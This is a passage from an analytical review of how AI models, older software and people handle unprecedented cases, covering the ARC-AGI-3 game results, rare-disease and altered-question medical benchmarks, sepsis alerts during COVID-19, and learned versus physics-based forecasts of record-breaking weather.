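On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more trial and error than people even after they learned to win. Astra noted the objects, rules and planned moves of each game in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine can only repeat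 what its examples contained. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

The games may not have been entirely new to the models by September. Anyone could play the public ones from March, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of imitations. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, perhaps by accident. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained Astra on games in this style. The private games differ from the public ones, so such training would have taught the model the format more than the answers.

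Knowing the format can help with some new games but not others. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game but stayed at 0 on a further one. Astra's nearly perfect score on 55 of the private games required a broader ability than knowledge of the format. These results suggest that machines have improved very quickly at new tasks in a known format, and that the best machine now does better than most people on such tasks.

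### A world that waits for the player

The foundation itself says the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Three differences between the games and the real world matter most for judging how a machine would handle an emergency.

The people tested on ARC-AGI-3 had come to a testing centre, and the instructions at the March release told the model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. Because both were given these signs that a test had begun, ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player copes with something new, but not whether the player would notice it during a long stretch of routine work. At that noticing step, novelty detectors raised a thousand false alarms for each real one, and pilots who knew the right procedure still responded poorly.

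The game also puts no time pressure on the player. Nothing moves until the player does, and thinking time doesn't affect the score. The designers chose this to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Astra's result therefore doesn't indicate how it would do in a stalling aircraft, where the situation gets worse while the pilot works it out.

Finally, mistakes in these games had minor consequences. A player who makes one loses a few points at most, and can usually undo the move or restart the level. Players are meant to learn the rules by trying things to see what happens. A driver who meets floodwater can't safely test its depth by driving in. He has to decide from what he already knows, and the safest choice may be to do nothing new, which would score zero in these games.

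A test closer to an emergency would combine the two designs. A model such as Astra would play a familiar game for hours, with a clock running and no second attempts, and then the testers would change a rule without telling it.

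## Medical tests and hospital records

An exceptional case in medicine can be a rare disease, a familiar illness with an unusual feature, or part of a change that affects all patients at once. A child may have a genetic disorder that specialists have described in detail but only a few hundred people share. Emergency doctors often see drowsy patients on blood thinners, but occasionally one has a peculiarity that makes the usual response wrong. In early 2020, a new virus changed the mix of patients in many hospitals within weeks. Language models have beaten doctors at diagnosing difficult published cases, but their record on familiar illnesses with unusual features is mixed. The pandemic tested an older generation of hospital software, which performed poorly.

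### Diseases most doctors never see

A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review of the evidence, notes that doctors have described more than 7,000 such diseases and that patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis. Together, rare diseases are common, like the unlikely aircraft faults in Licklider's argument. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, estimate that 3.5 to 8 per cent of people have one. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would therefore have 70 to 160 with some rare disease. But if a particular disease affects 1 person in 100,000, the chance that at least one of those patients has it is only 2 per cent.

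A doctor can work for decades without seeing most of these diseases. A language model's training data may include reports from doctors worldwide who have seen them. A case that is unprecedented in the doctor's experience can then be only rare in the model's training data, which gives the model an advantage on the cases that the old formula assigns to people.

The best-known test of this is Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which used 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published since 2017. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or machine could then ask questions, order tests and, when ready, commit to one diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case lacked a requested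 test, this model generated a plausible result, so that a missing result wouldn't reveal which tests mattered.

Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain took part, and their median experience was 12 years. The researchers compared them with ordinary language models and with MAI-DxO, a system that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one panel member keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one.

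| | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, economical setting | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Even the best doctor, at 41 per cent, did worse than GPT-4o. The doctors worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the machines' results on all 304. However, the machines tended to do slightly better on the recent cases.

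However, the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, language models or other online sources, mainly because they could have found the published answers there. At work, doctors can look things up and call a colleague. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case, although they had no time limit. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) explains that in the journal's original format, an expert physician works through the possible diagnoses before the answer appears. Such experts would be much harder to beat if they could use their usual books and consult colleagues. The result shows that a machine can beat an unaided generalist on these cases, which matters most where a generalist is the only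 doctor available.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the models' lead. The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but a developer may still have trained a model on some of them. However, most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models did no worse on these. The grading also seems to have been fair, although o3 itself did it, using rules that doctors wrote. When doctors regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on five, and thought its grading was too strict on four of those.

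### Suspecting a rare disease in the first place

A more serious limitation is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that suggested an exotic disease for every patient could do well on this test but cause a lot of needless worry and surgery in a real clinic. The test measures how well a doctor or machine responds to a difficult case, but provides little evidence of whether either would recognise one among hundreds of ordinary patients with tiredness or stomach pain.

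Some newer systems separate recognition from diagnosis. *RareLens* (2026) describes one with a module that estimates the risk of a rare disease before another module proposes diagnoses. An alert for rare diseases in general is much more likely to be useful than an alert for any one of them. If 5 per cent of patients have some rare disease, and an alert catches 80 per cent of them with false alarms on 10 per cent of the rest, about 3 in 10 alerts will be right. With an equally accurate alert for a single disease that affects 1 person in 100,000, only about 1 alert in 12,500 would be right.

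### A catalogue against a language model

Older software can also diagnose rare diseases. Exomiser, which many genetics laboratories use, compares a list of the patient's signs with a catalogue of each disease's typical signs. It can also use the patient's DNA, but Reese and colleagues turned that feature off to compare Exomiser fairly with seven language models. They tested on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases.

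| | Right diagnosis ranked first (%) | Right diagnosis in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5 | 58.5 |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6 | 36.8 |

The language models did worse than Exomiser even though the cases came from published articles, which may have been in their training data. Exomiser may have had a similar advantage, since its catalogue also draws on published reports. The researchers belong to the group that developed Exomiser. They gave the models a list of standardised medical terms instead of a doctor's ordinary notes, and this format probably suited Exomiser better. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's would probably do better.

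Still, the result is a good example of programmed automation handling rare events well. Once somebody has described a disease and added it to the catalogue, the program can find it as easily as a common one, even if the last case was nine years ago in another country. If nobody has described the disease, the program can only offer the nearest match in the catalogue.

Extra training on medical cases doesn't reliably help language models with rare diseases. In the test by Reese and colleagues, the three models specialised for medicine did worse than all the general-purpose ones. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on example diagnoses improved results on similar patients but often worsened them on unfamiliar groups, including a group with rare diseases. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised which symptoms go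 with which disease. When they instead trained a model to search medical sources and similar past cases, it did better on rare diseases.

Several of the strongest systems now look things up in this way. DeepRare, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, ranks possible diagnoses from a range of 3,134 diseases and cites evidence for each. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), specialists checked 180 of its cases and found its references 95.4 per cent accurate on average. The diagnoses themselves are harder to get right. Searching also takes time, and *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) left DeepRare out of a test with more than 10,000 cases because it needed 5 to 10 minutes for each. The doctors in Microsoft's study took longer, even though they were not allowed to look anything up.

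### When the usual answer is wrong

People who have solved many similar problems tend to reach for the same method even when it no longer works, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. The old formula implies that machines are more prone to it than people are. Ordinary medical exams can't test this because the usual answer is nearly always right, and models now score too high on them for the results to be informative. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) lists a top score of 96.5 per cent on questions from the American licensing exam, and the company has stopped running the test on new models.

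In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered questions from the same exam collection by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. The medical problems stayed the same, so they argued that a model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should still get the question right.

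| Model | Original questions (% right) | Altered questions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 |

Every model did worse on the altered questions, but the scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell the least. The altered questions are harder in one respect, because a student has to decide that even the best of the other options isn't good enough. This resembles novelty detection, since the right response is to notice that the case doesn't fit the list. However, "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100 per cent. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors, so their results can't show whether people would have done better.

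### The patient without a brain

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions they wrote in which a familiar response seems right but is wrong. In one question, a patient on a blood thinner has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more information. The questions require no specialist knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each one.

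Five doctors averaged 66 per cent, while the four best models scored between 48 and 52 per cent. Some of the models' mistakes were absurd. For example, OpenAI's o1 wrote that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist. The models also tended to repeat a wrong answer when the researchers asked the question 15 times with trivial changes to the patient's age. A supervisor who took consistency as a sign of reliability would have trusted many of those answers.

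That gap closed quickly when members of the same group, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), gave the questions to newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 per cent, and its score and those of three other models did not differ significantly from the doctors'. But the comparison included only five doctors, whose true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55 to 75 per cent, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The first team had also put the questions online, so developers may have trained some of the newer models on them.

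The retest gives some support to the idea that people and machines make different errors. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the doctors were wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of these, reliably wrong on 5 and inconsistent on the other 4, so it would have been a useful second opinion on about half of them. But the machine would then be helping people with unusual cases, which reverses the old formula, in which people help machines with them.

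Kim and colleagues admit that doctors are unlikely to meet these exact patients. Like varied pilot training, the questions test whether somebody can abandon a habit, but they don't measure how often such a habit causes harm in a hospital.

### Changing one decisive detail

A larger test suggests that the problem remained when M-ARC's scores caught up. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 5,383 pairs of case descriptions covering 49 common diseases. The two descriptions in a pair are almost the same, but the second changes the decisive details, which changes the correct diagnosis. A model that relies on the general look of the case will give the same answer to both.

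OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the first version in about 54 of every 100 pairs. When given the second version of those 54, it repeated the old diagnosis in 28, gave the correct new one in 16 and named some other disease in 10. In more than 35 per cent of its errors it ignored the decisive symptom, rather like the radiologists who looked at the gorilla and didn't report it. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis more often, in 61 per cent of the pairs whose first version it had diagnosed correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less often, in 43 per cent.

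The researchers made the pairs hard on purpose by choosing cases in which the two leading diagnoses had started out almost equally probable, which helps to explain why GPT-5 got barely half of even the unaltered versions right. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96 per cent. But no physicians took the test, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistakes. Five doctors missed a third of the M-ARC questions on average, so it would be surprising if all physicians did well on this test.

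Chen and colleagues also built a system that has to list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and look for symptoms that should be present but aren't. With this system, a smaller model got both versions right in 24 per cent of pairs, up from 12 per cent. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the test, because the system had been trained on other pairs made in the same way.

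The accuracy of models released in 2026 still depends on the form of the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models, some released as recently as June and July 2026, on medical exam questions with and without the list of possible answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent with the list to 50.9 per cent without it. This drop overstates the weakness, since a list allows lucky guesses and some exam questions are vague without one. But patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses, so the lower figure is closer to what a doctor would experience when using such a model.

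Nananukul and Kejriwal checked for memorisation by giving the models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of those questions before, although distinctive choices can also make a question easy to guess. The models answered the questions they couldn't reconstruct about as well as the ones they could. So memorised questions don't seem to account for the high exam scores, even if the models rely on the answer choices more than a good doctor should.

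### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic tested hospital software on a change its designers had not anticipated. One widely used program was the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

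Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of sepsis alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many.

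It is unclear whether the model failed in this unprecedented situation, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure how many of the alerts were correct. The patients who remained in hospital were sicker than usual, and COVID-19 itself often causes sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) later found sepsis in 28 per cent of admissions with the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been right about the patient's condition. But the model could identify a very sick patient without indicating that the cause was new, and hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, which doctors treat with antibiotics that don't work against a virus.

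The model also had problems with ordinary patients. Another University of Michigan study, covering admissions in 2018 and 2019, found that it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Some of the problems people later blamed on the pandemic therefore occurred because the model was already weak.

People noticed the change first, but simple monitoring could have detected it too. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had stayed between 9 and 10 per cent for two months before the first cases. It reached 15 per cent in the third week of the pandemic and 21 per cent in the fourth, which is about when Michigan switched the alerts off. With a chart of this share and a warning whenever it left its usual range, staff would have known that something was different about their patients or the model, though not what to do about it. A general change is much easier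 to detect than a single unusual patient because it affects thousands of records.

Wong and colleagues concluded that hospitals need to be able to check their models quickly and switch them off. Epic revised its model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Local training helps when one hospital's patients differ from another's, but a model trained on last year's patients can still make errors when a new disease arrives.

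Sepsis alerts seem worth having in normal times. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients were 19 per cent less likely to die where emergency departments used alerts, although better hospitals may be more likely to install them. False alarms remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model that detected 62 per cent of cases, with six false alerts for every correct one.

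### Learning about a new disease

Researchers also rushed to build models for COVID-19. A 2021 review by Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge and colleagues looked at programs meant to detect the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, of which 62 passed their basic quality checks. None of the models in those 62 studies was fit for use with patients. Some researchers had taken their COVID-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from children under six, so a program could score well by telling adults from children.

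These failures reflect hurried research more than the limits of machines. The researchers had few scans, often from doubtful sources, and many didn't test their models on patients from another hospital. But the failures also show that a machine-learning system can't help much with a new disease until somebody has collected good examples, which takes time that doctors in the first wave didn't have.

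By the end of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had recognised that something new was happening and reported a cluster of pneumonia cases they couldn't explain. Doctors were much less successful at guessing how to treat Covid-19. Many gave patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and in March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it for emergency use. The World Health Organization advised against giving steroids routinely, based on experience with other viruses. Within months, a large British trial called RECOVERY found that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives, and that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

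In the Massachusetts hospitals that Shappell and colleagues studied, the death rate among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4 per cent in the first three months to 14.9 per cent in the last three, near the end of 2022. The death rate for bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5 per cent throughout, so hospital care in general had not become much better or worse. But doctors' skill alone can't explain the fall, because by 2022 most patients had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections and the virus had changed.

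Much of the improvisation in this case failed, although improvising is what people are traditionally praised for. People did well to notice that the disease was new, doubt their own first answers and organise an experiment to check them. The hospital software of 2020 could do none of these things, and an individual doctor at the bedside could do only some of them, depending on thousands of colleagues and patients for the rest.

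## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather researchers can define an unprecedented event precisely and find many examples, whereas medical researchers often struggle to say whether a case is really new and have few new cases to count. For example, a July 2020 temperature is unprecedented for a place if it is higher than any July temperature recorded there from 1979 to 2017. A single year can supply thousands of such events because researchers can check so many places on Earth.

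Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells, each a quarter of a degree across, and checked each cell's weather twice a day. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. A record is also new only for its own place and month. A July temperature that has never occurred in Belgium may be ordinary in Spain, and a model trained on weather from the whole world has Spain's weather in its training data.

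Tests of how well forecasts predict record-breaking weather compare two kinds of automated model. Physics-based models are programmed to solve equations for how air moves, heats and cools, and these equations hold on a record day as on any other. Learned models are neural networks that developers fit to about 40 years of past weather. They predict the weather 6 or 12 hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Once trained, they run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models. The tests have not included human forecasters, so the results show which kind of model fails on unprecedented weather, but not whether a person would do better.

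### A model that had never seen a strong storm

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from a model's training data to be sure that such storms would be new to it. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes little compute to train. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained another version after deleting a quarter of the snapshots at random but keeping the strong storms.

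They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in one day. The control version and the version trained on all the data predicted this fairly well, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly to about Category 3.

The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken towards intensities found in that data. A few forecasts reached Category 5 pressures, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

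These forecasts were wrong, and nothing in the model's output indicated this or showed that the situation was new. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the model was about as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A confident forecast of a moderate storm is especially dangerous when a stronger one is coming, because it may persuade people not to evacuate a coast.

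The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Those storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

FourCastNet predicted strong cyclones better when its training data included strong ones from another ocean. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. Each version predicted that test storms in the ocean with the missing data would intensify, and many of the predicted storms reached Category 5. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms there did about as well as the version trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore apply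 what it had learned about strong storms in one region to another, but it could not predict their behavior from examples of weak storms alone. This may also explain why GraphCast, another learned model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, since Zhang and colleagues note that similar extremes had occurred in other regions.

Sun and colleagues think FourCastNet failed mainly because its training data lacked similar examples, rather than because of its errors in physics. In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure around the centre are in balance, and FourCastNet's storms violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But the version trained on all the data violated it just as badly and still predicted the storms' strength fairly well. Sun and colleagues expected other learned models to have the same weakness, although they tested only one model and one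 type of weather.

### Better on average, worse on records

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on many more events. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the most detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They mainly measured root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

Over all of 2020, all three learned models beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). GraphCast and FuXi also beat it on temperature at most lead times. But on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

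The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. They predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, as if each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. This tendency was much weaker in HRES. The learned models also predicted too few records.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as theory would suggest for curves extended beyond their data. They also found that the learned models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had trained on the same data. Adding more models of the same kind therefore provides little protection, as with a common-mode failure.

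### Judging only the days that turned out extreme

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. Part of their criticism is that Zhang and colleagues selected the record days once the outcomes were known, which creates a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose a town's record temperature is 40 degrees, and the same weather pattern occurs there on ten days. The temperature reaches 36 on nine of them and 41 on the other. Forecasters cannot tell from the available data which day will reach 41. One forecaster predicts the average, 36.5, every day. A second predicts 41 every day. A third picks one of the ten outcomes at random each morning.

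| Forecast | Typical error on the record day | Typical error over all ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 every day | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 41 every day | 0 | 4.7 |
| Random pick | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The alarmist forecasts the record day perfectly but is by far the worst overall. The first forecaster has the smallest error possible with a single number, but seems to underestimate extremes. If the hot day had reached 43 degrees, the average would have risen only to 36.7, and the error would have grown from 4.5 to 6.3.

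Developers usually train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, so the models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can underpredict more as researchers select more extreme events. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not enough to prove that the models have a ceiling.

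HRES is a single simulation, so it shows one possible outcome instead of an average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing it with a forecast of the average is unfair. Their objection is fair, but it can't fully explain why HRES does better on records. The last row of the table shows that a forecaster who picks a possible outcome at random does worse than the average even on the record day. HRES must therefore lean towards extremes, contain information that the learned models lack, or benefit from the way researchers score it.

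Zhang and colleagues tested for the dilemma in two ways. They reported errors across all days, and HRES was close to the learned models, whereas a model that forecast extremes too often would have had larger errors. They also compared how well each model predicted whether a record would occur, counting false alarms as well as misses, and HRES did better than all three learned models.

In a further check, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, taking only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES still had smaller errors, although there were far fewer cases. In the invented town, this check would include any of the nine days on which the alarmist was wrong and the other forecaster had also predicted a record. The check leaves out records that either model missed and false alarms from only one of them. Still, these checks make it unlikely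 that HRES had smaller errors simply because it exaggerated.

### Two versions of the same weather

Scoring is a more serious problem. Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. One is ERA5, which covers several decades and supplies most of the training data for learned models. Another is the European Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts.

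Even with a precise definition of a record, the list of records depends on which reconstruction of the weather a researcher uses. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues took the list of records from ERA5. They scored each system against its own data, as is usual, using ERA5 for the learned models and the operational analysis for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the test on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. The table shows typical errors, in degrees, for two-day forecasts of heat records in 2020, again using the list from ERA5.

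| | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES ranks last of the four in one column and first in the other, although the forecasts and events are the same. Scoring each system against its own data, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives an error of 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast. But this makes the task easier for HRES, because many of the events on the ERA5 list are less extreme in the operational analysis. Testing HRES on the records from its own list, as GraphCast already is, raises its error to 1.16 and roughly halves its lead over GraphCast.

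HRES still did better on records when Zhang and colleagues used the operational analysis for everything and tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had trained further on that analysis. The choice of data mattered less for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever reconstruction they used, although the learned models did better against ERA5 in cases where both kinds of model had predicted a wind record.

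### Forecasts that give probabilities

The forecasters in the invented town could not express the 10 per cent chance of breaking the record as a single temperature. Weather services estimate such chances with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 5 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble exceed the record, the estimated probability is 10 per cent.

The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Over ten days with one record, an honest forecaster who gives 10 per cent each day scores 0.09, an alarmist who gives 100 per cent scores 0.9, and somebody who rules out a record scores 0.1. The honest forecaster scores best, and because the score includes all ten days, nobody has to select days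 afterwards.

Some newer learned models also produce ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on heat in 2022. They compared both models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, with and without a simple statistical correction, at lead times of up to five days. The first column below shows how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble.

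| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast (%) | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16 | 14 |
| GenCast | 11–21 | 21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17 | 24 |

The first column covers only days with records, so it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. An ensemble can miss fewer records by spreading its forecasts too widely. The Brier score covers all days, so it is better evidence that the learned ensembles performed better.

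In London during the July 2022 heatwave, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low both 36 and 12 hours before the peak. The learned ensembles still assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. Their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot, however, so they weren't better everywhere.

The corrected ensemble adjusts the average and spread of new forecasts for each place, based on how forecasts from 2018 and 2019 compared with what happened. This was enough to prevent most of the complete misses. The physics-based ensemble therefore seems to have missed records mainly because of ordinary local errors and a range that was too narrow, not because its equations stopped working in unfamiliar heat. However, the correction also made records seem more likely than they were.

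Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles still did better, but 50 to 52 per cent of station records were higher than all of their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are probably unavoidable, because a forecast covers a whole grid cell while a thermometer measures one spot. When the researchers checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some times of day the physics-based ensemble predicted records better.

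### Far beyond the old record

Most records fall by a small margin, so a model could do well on them and still fail in the worst heatwaves. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this by measuring how far an event went beyond the record:

d = (x − r) / s

Here x is the new temperature, r is the old record and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest temperatures from year to year. If the July record is 38 degrees and July's highest temperature typically varies by 2 degrees, a temperature of 42 has a depth of 2.

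They compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one in 2022, again with ERA5 as the main reference. Their main score looks only at the part of the forecast above a threshold u:

S = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz, for z from u upwards

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. In effect, the score adds up a Brier score for every temperature above u. The researchers average it over all days, so false alarms count as well as misses.

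Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based one for temperatures above the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better for temperatures at least two standard deviations above it. The larger advantage at the higher threshold seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but most of that improvement came from days when temperatures did not get that high. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the learned ones made fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases in the whole year reached the higher threshold, and some of those may have come from the same heatwave. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

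Fewer false alarms are valuable, but they don't show that a model can predict the disasters that do happen. The results for cold are more convincing. There were 203 cold cases at the same depth, and all four learned ensembles forecast them better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. WeatherNext 2 had about half the physics-based ensemble's error.

For wind, the learned models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble tended to shrink for more extreme winds and at longer lead times. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were better at two days, but by ten days they were about 5 per cent worse than the ensemble on the most extreme winds. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was worse than the ensemble at every level of extremity.

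The choice of data also affects these results. The thresholds come from ERA5, and three of the four learned models were trained only on ERA5, so they share its climate. The physics-based ensemble has a slightly different climate, which may explain some of its false alarms. When the operational analysis was the reference, the three ERA5-trained models generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, but most of them still did better at thresholds further above it.

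### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For the 2025 season, they compared FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with a physics-based ensemble. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score.

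Its peak winds, however, were too weak, as were GenCast's, while those of the physics-based ensemble were within about 10 per cent of the reference. The spread of the learned forecasts also did not match their actual uncertainty. The weak winds may come partly from the training data, ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The learned models did reproduce the general tendency for lower pressure to accompany stronger wind.

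These storms were rare, but most were not unprecedented. The researchers also chose only storms that had formed, so the test didn't penalise a model for predicting cyclones that never appeared. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which a different physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles did.

### New to one place or new to the world

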